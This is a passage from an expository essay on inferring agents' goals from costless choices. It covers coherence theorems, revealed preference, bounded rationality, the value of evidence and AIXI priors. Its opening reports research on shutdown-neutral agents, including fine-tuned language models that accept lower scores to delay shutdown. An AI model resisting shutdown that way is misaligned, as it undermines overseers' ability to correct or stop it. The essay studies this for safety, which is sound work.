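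A 2026 follow-up, *Towards shutdownable agents*, extended the method to neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen in training. Agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with ordinary rewards. The gain in usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

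The same researchers fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written problems. Each problem offered a good and a bad long option, and a good and a bad short one. Before training, Qwen put 99.5% of its probability on the long options and Llama put 79%. After training, both put close to 50% on the long options in new problems, and they almost never chose a bad option.

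The researchers then tested whether this training would stop the models from accepting lower scores to delay shutdown. In 500 new problems, a model could accept a lower score at every possible run length in exchange for a better chance of a long run. The average probability of accepting this trade fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. This supports Thornley's prediction that random choice between lengths leads to neutrality, but a fully neutral agent would never accept the trade. The models were also only answering text questions about shutdown, and training them to do that neutrally is much easier than training them not to resist an actual attempt to turn them off.

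The researchers also gave the models 200 problems in which influencing shutdown cost nothing. Qwen showed almost no tendency either way, as the theory predicts in this case. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown, both in these problems and in others where influencing it would have improved its score for every length. This makes Llama safer than the theory requires when resistance costs nothing, but only because it learned a general tendency that also leads it to turn down better options.

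## What costless choices reveal about an agent's goals

The shutdown tests on Qwen and Llama measured the models' preferences by what the models would give up to satisfy them. This method doesn't work when every option is free, because the agent gives up only the options it didn't take. Its choices can still be evidence of its goals, but how much an observer can infer from them depends on what the observer already assumes.

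### Every policy maximizes something

An observer who assumes nothing about an agent's goals learns nothing about them, even from a complete record of what the agent would do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explains why in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Suppose the observer knows the agent's policy, the rule that says which action it takes after any history of events. Call the history h and the action a, and define a utility function:

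U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

U gives the agent 1 for each step at which it follows its policy. Over ten steps the agent scores 10, while an agent that departed from the policy even once would score at most 9. The agent therefore maximizes U, and a function like U can be built in the same way for any other policy.

Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A". Neither has a goal in the ordinary sense, but each maximizes a utility function, and Shah sees no particular way to exploit either.

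The second agent is hard to exploit, even when it loses money. Suppose someone offers to swap its pizza for one with a different topping, for one dollar. Its possible actions are "accept" and "decline", and it accepts because "accept" comes first alphabetically. After three such swaps it may have its first pizza back and three dollars less. But it has scored 3 out of 3 on U, the utility function that fits its policy, and it would have scored less by keeping its money. If the seller renamed the actions "yes" and "absolutely not", the agent would refuse every swap. Renaming the actions could show the observer that the agent responds to names, but U would fit the new behavior as well as the old.

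The problem remains despite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which states that an agent maximizes expected utility if its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms. An observer who sees only a policy in a world without chance has no lotteries to check. As Shah explains, the axioms then require only that the agent's preferences between outcomes be transitive, meaning that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. If each outcome is a whole history of the universe, the observer can satisfy this requirement by ranking the history the agent chose above the others.

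Shah disputes the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system must have goals. He agrees that nobody would build a brilliant robot that only twitches, but argues that this is a fact about people that decision theory doesn't imply.

The construction works whether or not actions use up resources. If twitching drains the robot's battery, U still gives each twitch a value of 1. The drained battery is evidence about the robot's goals only if the observer assumes that the robot would rather keep the charge. The observer also can't simply rule out utility functions that depend on actions, because people have such preferences. For example, someone may keep a promise even when breaking it would lead to a better outcome.

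### Three dollars for the same pizza

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, replies that this criticism overlooks the role of resources in coherence arguments. A coherence argument is meant to show that if an agent doesn't act as if it maximizes expected utility, it follows a strategy that another strategy dominates. Showing that an agent has done worse than it could have requires a resource that the agent can waste.

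In Wentworth's example, someone pays a dollar to swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom, another to swap mushroom for anchovy, and a third to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They end up with the same pizza and three dollars less. No utility function fits this behavior if the person cares only about toppings and money and always prefers more money. One can fit if, for example, it assigns value to the swaps themselves.

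The algebra shows what the price contributes. Let u be the value of a topping, p the price of a swap, and k the utility lost for each dollar, as before. A swap is worth making only if the new topping is better than the old one by at least kp:

u(mushroom) − u(pepperoni) ≥ kp

u(anchovy) − u(mushroom) ≥ kp

u(pepperoni) − u(anchovy) ≥ kp

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 3kp, which is impossible when k and p are both positive. When the swaps are free, the sum is 0 ≥ 0, and all three inequalities hold if the toppings are equally good. An agent that goes round the circle for free may therefore be indifferent between the toppings. So may an agent that pays a dollar for each swap but has no use for money, since k is then zero.

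Free swaps can't establish that an agent strictly prefers each topping to the last, so an observer can't conclude from them that the agent's preferences are circular. This is true even if circular preferences are a defect when nobody pays for them.

One payment is enough to make a cycle of choices contradictory. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a man pays a penny to replace a slice of mushroom pizza with pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free. He ends up with mushroom again and one penny less. Even the free swaps may use a resource, since Arbital's *Coherence theorems* points out that changing slices takes time.

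Wentworth calls a resource that works this way a "measuring stick of utility". More of the resource must be better, all else equal, and amounts must add up, so that three payments of one dollar make a loss of three dollars. An infinite supply can't serve as a measuring stick, because infinity minus three dollars is still infinity. Someone with infinite money can pay for the circle every day and never be worse off.

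The resource doesn't have to be valuable in itself. Yudkowsky imagines Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving lives. Among his options are these:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A liver transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | About $33,000 |
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |

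Robert doesn't mind spending money, so k is zero, but he can't spend the same dollar on two patients. If he buys the machine and the training but refuses the transplant, he acts as if a life is worth somewhere between $33,000 and $1 million. With unlimited money he would pay for all three. His choices would then fit any value above $1 million, and the observer would learn only that he wants to save lives.

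Even with unlimited money, Robert would reveal some of his priorities. If two patients needed the same liver, he could give it to only one, so his decision would show which life he would rather save.

Wentworth also describes a problem with using resources this way, which he calls the measuring stick problem. People know that money is a resource because they already know who uses it and what for. The problem is how to write a program that could find the resources in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics without being told where the agents are.

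Energy is an obvious candidate for the measuring stick, because agents with many different goals could use it. But energy that an enemy controls makes an agent worse off, so the measure should count only the energy the agent itself controls. That requires knowing what counts as an agent, which the measuring stick was supposed to help determine.

### Shopping without a budget

Economists face a similar problem when they infer preferences from purchases. Some utility function always fits a record of what a shopper bought on several days and at what prices, because a shopper who values every basket equally has no reason to buy a different one.

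Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, makes the question harder by assuming that the shopper is never satiated, meaning that for any basket, some slightly different basket would be better. The shopper's budget then becomes informative, because a shopper who spends more than necessary passes up something better.

For example, suppose apples cost $1 and bananas $2 on Monday, and a shopper buys one apple and two bananas for $5. On Tuesday the prices swap, and the shopper buys two apples and one banana, again for $5. Tuesday's basket would have cost only $4 on Monday, and the shopper could have improved it with the dollar left over, so the shopper must value Monday's basket more. But Monday's basket would have cost only $4 on Tuesday, which implies the opposite. No utility function without satiation fits both purchases.

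Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases contains no contradictions of this kind, including longer chains of them, then some utility function that always increases with more of any good fits the whole record.

Now suppose that fruit is free. Neither basket costs less than the other on either day, so the contradiction disappears. But if we still assume that the shopper is never satiated, there is always a better basket to take, because the free fruit is unlimited. A shopper who could take any amount but stops at three pieces can be choosing the best basket only if three pieces are enough.

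If fruit is free and a shopper takes one apple and two bananas on Monday, then two apples and one banana on Tuesday, the two baskets must be equally good to the shopper, and no other basket could be better. Purchases at a price couldn't show that no other basket is better, since a shopper who stops at $5 may have wanted more fruit but run out of money. Real shoppers also have limits other than money, so someone who leaves free bananas behind may just not want to carry them home.

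### The coherence argument

Coherence arguments have had an important place in debates about advanced AI. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some theorems state that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So people will be able to represent these agents as maximizing expected utility.

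A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers who use dominance arguments often also claim that agents that avoid dominated strategies will pursue goals in dangerous ways, such as by resisting shutdown.

The second premise is plausible when the agent loses something by following a dominated strategy. Shah notes that if people could see such a failure in a superintelligent agent, the agent could see it too. But he allows that the agent might not fix the failure because doing so isn't worthwhile. If the agent loses nothing by going in circles, even a very small effort to fix the failure could be more than the fix is worth.

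Thornley argued in 2023 that the first premise is false. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. It assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms and derives a utility function from them. Other theorems show that an agent can accept bets that are certain to lose money, but only if its probabilities are inconsistent, so these theorems constrain the agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

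The complete class theorem is the closest match, and it does concern dominated policies. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete, and completeness rules out incomparable options. As the ice cream swaps showed, an agent that can't compare some options can still avoid being exploited.

Shah replied with a small theorem of his own about how much an agent would pay to move from one world to another. Suppose the agent would never pay a positive total for a series of moves that ends where it began. Then if it would pay to move from world x to world y, and from y to z, someone would have to pay it to move from z back to x. Otherwise it would lose money by returning to where it started.

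Thornley answered that this rules out circular preferences but falls well short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah accepted this, but thought it unreasonable to call an informal statement of a theorem false for omitting an assumption. By the end, they largely agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about how serious the omission was. I think Thornley has the stronger argument, because the omitted assumption, completeness, is the one that agents like his would violate.

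Shah's theorem also does not constrain an agent that never pays. If A(x, y) is zero for every pair of worlds, the total price of every circle is zero, so the agent meets the condition however it moves.

Even if the argument's conclusion is true, the agent may not have goals in the ordinary sense, since the twitching robot also maximizes expected utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah about how much this matters. She thinks coherence arguments imply a force toward goal-directed behavior, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. But that force has to come from what an agent loses by being incoherent, so it should be weak when the agent loses little and absent when it loses nothing.

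Bales suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that asking what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop is sometimes more useful than building a formal model of how it decides. This seems right in particular for agents that face no costs, because a formal model with an unrestricted utility function fits whatever they do.

### When only the ending matters

Observers can learn something from an agent's free choices if they know what kind of thing the agent cares about. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) shows this without trades or prices. In his model, an agent moves through a series of states, and its current state and action fully determine the next state. The agent cares only about its state at a final time T, so nothing that happens earlier adds to or subtracts from its utility.

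Suppose the state is the topping on an agent's pizza, which can be pepperoni, mushroom or anchovy. The agent can switch toppings for free at every step, but its policy is always to keep the one it has. If it starts with pepperoni, it ends with pepperoni, which is optimal only if pepperoni is at least as good as the other two. The same reasoning applies when it starts with mushroom or anchovy, so the policy can be optimal only if the agent values all three equally.

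Wentworth generalizes this using V(S, t), the value of the best final state that the agent can reach from state S at time t. An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest V. Suppose the agent can move to either X or Y from two different states at the same time step, and it moves to X from one and to Y from the other. The first choice requires V(X, t) ≥ V(Y, t) and the second requires the reverse, so the two values must be equal, and the final states that the policy reaches from X and Y must be equally good.

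These equalities can form chains. If the agent's choices require final states P and Q to have equal values, and also Q and R, then P and R must have equal values too. By the theorem, if the chains connect every final state, the policy can be optimal only if the agent is indifferent between all final states. Otherwise, the policy is optimal for at least one ranking in which some final states are better than others.

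We can't use the theorem to tell an indifferent agent from one that fails to get what it wants, because neither agent's choices fit a strict ranking of the final states. Charging for swaps could tell them apart, since an indifferent agent would stop swapping if each swap cost a penny.

Costs can hide an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent values three toppings at 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and switching costs 1. No switch is worth making, so the agent keeps whatever it has, and an observer who overlooked the cost would wrongly conclude that it doesn't care about toppings. If switching were free, it would move to the best topping and stay there. Free choices are therefore better evidence of how an agent ranks outcomes, though choices with a cost better show how much the differences matter to it.

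Wentworth rules out this mistake by assuming that nothing before the final time affects the agent's utility. Without this assumption, an observer could make any policy optimal by attaching arbitrary rewards to earlier steps, as in Shah's construction. Wentworth adds that Shah knew his criticism was misleading in isolation and used it to make a different point.

The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Without this assumption, the proof fails completely, although Wentworth expects the theorem's main lessons to still hold. The theorem extends easily to nearly optimal agents, whose inconsistent choices show that two values are close instead of exactly equal.

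A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that this answer to Shah is true but almost empty. An agent that maximizes utility over a restricted set of outcomes could well be dangerous, but the theorem gives no reason to think a superintelligent system would be such an agent. The commenter is right about that. Observers can use the theorem to work out what follows if the agent cares only about final states, but they need other evidence to know whether it does.

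### A free improvement with no expected value

Even an agent that satisfies all of the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms may be indifferent to a free improvement. Savage's theory, published in 1954, derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a proof that agents who follow these axioms can be indifferent between two acts even when one dominates the other.

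A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose there is one possible state for each whole number from 1 upward, and the agent gives every state a probability of zero while being certain that one of them will occur. Ordinary probability theory rules this out because the probabilities of the states would have to add up to 1, but Savage's theory allows it because it requires probabilities to add up only for finite collections of events.

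Now let act g bring 1/n more utility than act f in state n, so that g is better in every state. The first hundred states have a total probability of zero, and in every later state g is better by less than 1/100, so its expected advantage is at most 1/100. The same reasoning works for any number of states in place of a hundred, so the expected advantage must be zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between f and g, even if g is free.

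The tie depends on the improvement shrinking toward zero. If g gave even a billionth of a unit more utility than f in every state, its expected utility would be a billionth of a unit higher, and the agent would prefer g.

The 2026 post extends the result to uncountable sets of states with an additional axiom of set theory. It doesn't claim that expected utility theory is wrong or that anyone could run a money pump on these agents. In reply to a reader, its author agrees that the problem disappears under the standard rules of probability, which let probabilities add up over infinite lists of events and exclude some sets of states. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026), a conference paper on the same problem, lists other solutions, such as restricting the possible outcomes or adding a rule against dominated acts.

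This is unlikely to matter for real machines, which can distinguish only finitely many states. But it is a gap in the most general coherence arguments, because Savage's axioms alone don't guarantee that an agent will take a free option that is certain to be better. An observer who fits an expected utility model to the agent's choices might also wrongly conclude that neither act is better than the other.

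### Language models with coins

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared the choices that three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, made when options were free and when they had a price. They tested whether the models' behavior matched their stated preferences, as a possible way to measure the welfare of AI systems.

Researchers first asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about. They then built a virtual environment with four rooms, each with 20 letters for the model to read and answer. One room had letters about the model's favorite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism of the model. After a tour of the rooms, the model could move around, read letters or wait.

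Each model completed ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the free condition, entering a room cost nothing. In the fee condition, the model had 200 coins to spend, and after it had read four letters the researchers began charging it to enter rooms: 20 coins for the favorite room, 2 for the criticism room and 10 for either of the others. In the reward condition, the model started with no coins, and after four letters it began to earn them for entering rooms: 2 for the favorite room, 20 for the criticism room and 10 for either of the others.

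The average numbers of letters per session were:

| Model and room | Free | Fees | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, favorite topics | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4, criticism | 2.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4, favorite topics | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Sonnet 4, criticism | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7, favorite topics | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 3.7, criticism | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

(For Opus 4's reading of criticism under fees, 4.4 is the average of the ten sessions; the paper's own summary gives 4.0.)

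When rooms were free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 favored the topics they had said they liked. Those topics made up 42% of the letters Opus 4 read and 55% of those Sonnet 4 read, compared with the 25% expected from choosing rooms at random. Sonnet 3.7 was close to random at 26%. Fees reduced Opus 4's share to 36% and Sonnet 4's to 28%.

Tagliabue and Dung take these results as a sign that the two newer models strongly prefer their favorite topics, because people usually buy much less of something when its price rises. But the comparison with people works only if the models valued the coins. The researchers never gave the coins a use, and they acknowledge that it's unclear how much the models valued them.

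The models could also easily afford the fees. A model that paid 20 coins to enter the favorite room could stay and read all 20 letters, so each letter cost as little as one coin. In the sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with between 128 and 198 of its 200 coins. Sonnet 4 finished with 130 on average and ran out only once, while Sonnet 3.7 averaged 173. The limit B almost never mattered and k is unknown, so continuing to visit the expensive room is weak evidence of a strong preference.

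Sonnet 4's large drop is hard to interpret for a different reason. The model often got stuck in loops during the fee condition, and it failed to account for the rule that paying once let it keep reading. Some of the drop may therefore come from misinterpreting the rules.

In the reward condition, the models seemed to treat coins as worth having, even though they couldn't spend them. Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the criticism room repeatedly and averaged about 1,150 coins per session. Sonnet 4 collected 1,162 in one session, and Opus 4 collected 306 in another. But the models earned coins just for entering a room, so they could collect them without reading the criticism. In one session, Opus 4 decided to stop visiting rooms because it thought it was only accumulating coins.

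Time was limited even in the free condition. Sessions lasted 20 minutes, or 10 for Sonnet 3.7, and even Sonnet 4 read only about 17 of the 80 letters on average. Reading one letter left less time for the others, which may be part of the reason that free choices revealed a preference at all. A model with enough time could have read all 80 letters, and the totals would then have shown no difference between the rooms.

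Tagliabue and Dung suggest that future experiments attach costs and rewards to a single behavior. Charging coins for each letter would do this, but only if the model could also spend them on something else it wants and had too few to buy everything.

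## When thinking and information are free

To act on its preferences, an agent has to know which option serves them best. It can find out by thinking harder about what it already knows or by gathering more evidence, and both normally take time and effort. If both were free and agents could get evidence without acting on the world, two agents with the same goal could keep thinking and looking until they agreed, and little besides ties would make their choices arbitrary. When an agent has to learn from the results of its own actions, its choices can be arbitrary for other reasons, even if it can compute without limit.

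### Perfect and bounded rationality

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed so far. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), argue that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. A chess program could find the move that was best when it started by searching every line of play to the end of the game, but the search might take 10^50 times longer than the clock allows, so the program would lose on time before it finished.

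Theorists responded by studying bounded rationality, which means choosing well given limits on information, time and computation. The economist Herbert Simon, who proposed the idea, mostly studied agents that stop at the first good enough solution. The statistician I. J. Good suggested that agents should maximize expected utility while accounting for the time and effort deliberation takes. But deciding how much to deliberate also takes deliberation, and Russell and Subramanian note that this is often harder than the original problem.

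They therefore ask which program an agent should run, instead of which action it should take. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, on average over the environments it may face, as any other program its machine could run. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must have the best expected score in tournament chess, even if nobody knows which.

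If computation took no time and memory were unlimited, an agent would behave the same way under all of these standards in any problem that a program can solve. The exhaustive chess program would move at once, no other program could do better, and deliberation would not reduce the value of its move.

As with other resources, "free" can mean that thinking has no price or that it has no limit. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent can use three decision procedures. One takes 2 seconds and recommends an action worth 0.2 on average, another takes 5 seconds and recommends one worth 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and recommends one worth 0.7. With a known deadline, the agent should run the best procedure that finishes in time. With a fixed price per second, it should run the procedure that is worth most after subtracting the price of its running time:

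| Conditions | Best procedure | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline and no price | 7 seconds | 0.7 |
| Deadline after 6 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Price of 0.05 per second | 7 seconds | 0.35 |
| Price of 0.1 per second | All three tie | 0 |
| Price of 0.15 per second | 2 seconds | −0.1 |

The tie exists only because thinking uses resources. An uncertain deadline again changes which choice is best. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, running only the slowest procedure has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Running the fastest and then the 5-second one has an expected value of 0.25, because the agent soon has a result it can use if the deadline arrives before the second procedure finishes.

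*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes the same division in game theory, where some models lower an agent's payoff for computing and others limit how much it can compute. In one example, an agent sees a number and wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether it is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, or gets $1 for passing. If long calculations lower its payoff, the agent may sensibly pass on all but the easiest numbers, whereas it would never need to pass if calculation were free.

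### A price for precision

An agent that subtracts the cost of thinking from the utility of each option faces an infinite regress, because comparing the new totals also takes thinking, and the agent should subtract that cost too. The regress is harmless when thinking is free, since there is nothing to subtract at any level. For other agents, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, avoid it by supposing that the agent never calculates the cost. The agent thinks until something interrupts it, and its choice looks to an outside observer like a trade-off between utility and the cost of deliberation.

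In this model, the agent starts with a prior Q, which gives the probability that it would take each action without thinking. Deliberation changes Q into new probabilities P, and larger changes take more thinking.

They work out the cost by treating deliberation as a random search. If an agent draws options from its prior until it finds one in a target set, and each draw succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require the cost to vary continuously with p and to rise as p falls. It must also add up over stages, so that halving the options twice costs the same as cutting them straight to a quarter. Only −(1/a) log p meets these requirements, where a is some positive number. The agent then chooses P to maximize

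Σ P(x)·U(x) − (1/a) Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first part is expected utility. The sum in the second part is the divergence of P from Q, which is zero when the two are the same, and 1/a is the price of each unit of divergence. The solution is

P(x) = Q(x)·exp(a·U(x)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two actions with utilities 1 and 0, and the prior gives each a probability of one half:

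| a | Probability of the better action | Cost of thinking | Expected utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Limit as a grows | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At a = 0 the penalty for thinking is infinite, so the agent does none and acts on its prior. As a rises, the penalty per unit of thinking falls and the agent's choice becomes less random. The total penalty is slightly higher at a = 5 than at a = 1, because the agent does almost six times as much thinking at a fifth of the penalty per unit.

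Suppose there are three actions with utilities 1, 1 and 0, and priors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the agent starts out favoring the worst action. At a = 1 the probabilities are about 0.29, 0.44 and 0.27. In the limit they are 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so the prior no longer affects whether the agent chooses the worst action. It still determines how the agent divides its choices between the two tied actions, whose probabilities stay in the ratio 2 to 3 throughout.

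Ortega and colleagues describe the agent in the limit as choosing uniformly among the best options, but their formula implies this only when those options have equal priors. The limit also differs slightly from free thinking. When thinking is completely free, the second part of the objective has zero weight, and any division of probability between the two best actions is optimal. The 2-to-3 ratio therefore depends on that part having some weight, however small.

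Even when thinking uses few resources, an agent's prior can keep it from choosing the better action. If the better of two actions has a prior probability of one in a million and a utility advantage of 1, the agent is as likely to take it as not only once a reaches about 13.8. If the advantage is only 0.01, a has to reach about 1,380. If the prior is exactly zero, the agent never takes the action at any finite value of a, because the formula multiplies by the prior.

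Describing a tied option more finely can split it into several, but in this model the split doesn't change their total probability if they share the original option's prior. Suppose the first of the three actions comes in ten versions that don't differ in any way the agent cares about, and they share its prior of 0.2. In the limit, their total probability is still 0.4, as it would be for any number of versions.

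It is less clear how well the model describes real deliberation. Its central assumption is that a single number, a, can represent every limit on an agent's time, memory and computing power. Ortega and colleagues also acknowledge that someone can always construct an objective that a given policy maximizes, as Shah did for the twitching robot. The formula is useful here because it separates two sources of randomness. Loosening the limits on thinking removes the randomness that comes from not having worked out which option is best, but the agent can still pick freely between options that are equally good.

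### Free evidence

Thinking harder doesn't help when an agent lacks the relevant facts. In 1967 Good proved that, under certain assumptions, looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers an agent's expected utility. Frank Ramsey had already reached this result in an unpublished note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds that a 1931 paper by Hosiasson also anticipated the argument.

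Suppose two states of the world are equally likely. A risky act yields 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, and a safe act yields 6 in both. Without evidence, the risky act has an expected payoff of 5, so the agent takes the safe act and gets 6. If it can find out the state for free, it takes the risky act in the good state and the safe act in the bad one, for an expected payoff of (10 + 6)/2 = 8. It would give up as much as 2 in payoff to get this information.

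The proof compares two quantities. Let A_j be the available acts, e_k the possible results of looking, and EU(A_j | e_k) the expected utility of an act after a given result:

- Deciding now is worth the maximum over j of Σ P(e_k)·EU(A_j | e_k).
- Looking first is worth Σ P(e_k)·(the maximum over j of EU(A_j | e_k)).

An agent that looks before deciding can choose the best act for each possible result, instead of one act for all of them. Looking first can't be worth less than deciding now, because the agent could always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway.

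Evidence can still be worthless. If a forecast of the state is right 80% of the time, following it gives an expected payoff of 7. If it's right only 60% of the time, a good forecast raises the expected payoff of the risky act to 6, which is no more than the safe act pays, so the forecast neither helps nor hurts the agent.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and updates by conditionalization, meaning its new probability for each state is its old probability for that state given the evidence. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to agents that are unsure exactly what they have observed and update by a more general rule. But agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes instead of maximizing expected utility can have reason to avoid free evidence.

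The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that agents often have good reason to doubt this, and that rationality can then require them to reject free and relevant evidence. In the example above, suppose the agent has a probability q of reacting to the evidence backwards, taking the safe act in the good state and the risky act in the bad one. Reacting backwards has an average payoff of 3, so looking has an average payoff of 8 − 5q. If q is above 0.4, the agent should refuse to look. Teachers who grade essays without checking the names do so for a similar reason, since knowing who wrote an essay could bias the grade.

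Finally, looking must not change how well the available acts would turn out. A robber may have a reason to threaten a bank clerk who learns the safe's combination, and a reader who looks up the ending of a detective novel may enjoy the book less. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" if it is meant to cover every informed decision. That seems right, but these cases don't count against the theorem if "free" means that looking has no effect the agent cares about other than the effect on its choice.

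When the assumptions hold, free evidence makes choices depend less on an agent's initial beliefs. The two agents in the earlier example open different doors because one is 60% confident that the prize is behind the left door and the other only 40%. If both can look through a window first, they will open the same door.

When evidence has a cost, an agent may do best to ignore some of it. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. It can read signals that are all equally likely to be right, at a cost of c each. Suppose a correct guess is worth 1, each signal is right 60% of the time, c is 0.02, and the agent decides in advance how many signals to read. It should then read three, which makes it right about 65% of the time. If signals were free, it would read them all, and 101 signals would make it right about 98% of the time.

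Stopping once they feel confident could explain why people give too much weight to first impressions, and how two people with slightly different beliefs can be given the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose the early evidence supports one conclusion and the later evidence supports the opposite more strongly. The person who leaned toward the first conclusion soon becomes confident enough to stop reading, while the other person reads on and reaches the opposite conclusion. Neither would have a reason to stop if reading were free.

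Free action also changes which information has value. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, a safe with a 40-digit binary combination contains a secret number. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination leaves about a million possibilities instead of a trillion, so most agents would pay for them. The usual calculation gives these digits no value, because learning them doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the secret. That is correct for an agent that can try every combination for free, since it will open the safe anyway.

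### An agent with unlimited computation

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an agent with no limit on computation. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It aims to maximize its expected total reward, usually with less weight on later rewards.

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment in a very large class, which we can call M. These are roughly the environments whose probabilities a program could approximate ever more closely from below. Each environment ν has a prior weight w(ν) greater than zero, and the weights add up to at most 1. A standard choice is

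w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. The weighted sum of all the environments is called a universal mixture, ξ, and AIXI follows a policy that is optimal in ξ.

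According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent gets a higher expected reward when averaged over environments weighted by AIXI's own prior. Other agents may still get more reward in a particular environment. AIXI is incomputable, so no program could implement it exactly, even with unlimited time.

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Theorists use a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, but there are infinitely many of these. The choice makes little difference for prediction. An agent that uses a prior like this one to predict a computable sequence of bits makes a limited number of errors, and switching machines changes the limit only by a constant.

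A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it can learn from every mistake. But AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. To learn what another action would do, it has to give up the reward it expected from its current policy, even though its computation is unlimited.

### Priors that experience never corrects

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that which policies are optimal can depend heavily on the choice of universal Turing machine. They proved that if an agent has a finite lifetime of m steps and gives no weight to rewards after step m, there is a universal mixture ξ′ for which every policy is optimal.

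The proof works by scrambling the agent's actions. Suppose each action is 0 or 1. Leike and Hutter construct a machine whose programs all begin with a key of m bits. The machine reverses the agent's action at each step where the key contains a 1. All keys are equally likely, so the environment receives 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does. Earlier steps don't help the agent work out the rest of the key, because each step uses a new random bit.

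Every policy then ties, so the agent's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties, although its goal is still to maximize reward. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The theorem also stops applying if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that prevents a version of AIXI with limited computation from taking any action.

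A second theorem gives the opposite result, in which one arbitrary policy is uniquely best. Let V(π, ξ, h) be the expected reward from following policy π in the mixture ξ after history h, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem is:

*Let π be any computable policy, ξ any universal mixture and ε any number above zero. There is a universal mixture ξ′ such that, after any history h that is consistent with π and for which V(π, ξ, h) > ε, the action that π recommends is the only optimal action in ξ′.*

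Leike and Hutter call the prior behind ξ′ dogmatic. It assigns a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves just like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but that gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates, which they call "hell". It assigns a weight of ε/2 to the original mixture ξ.

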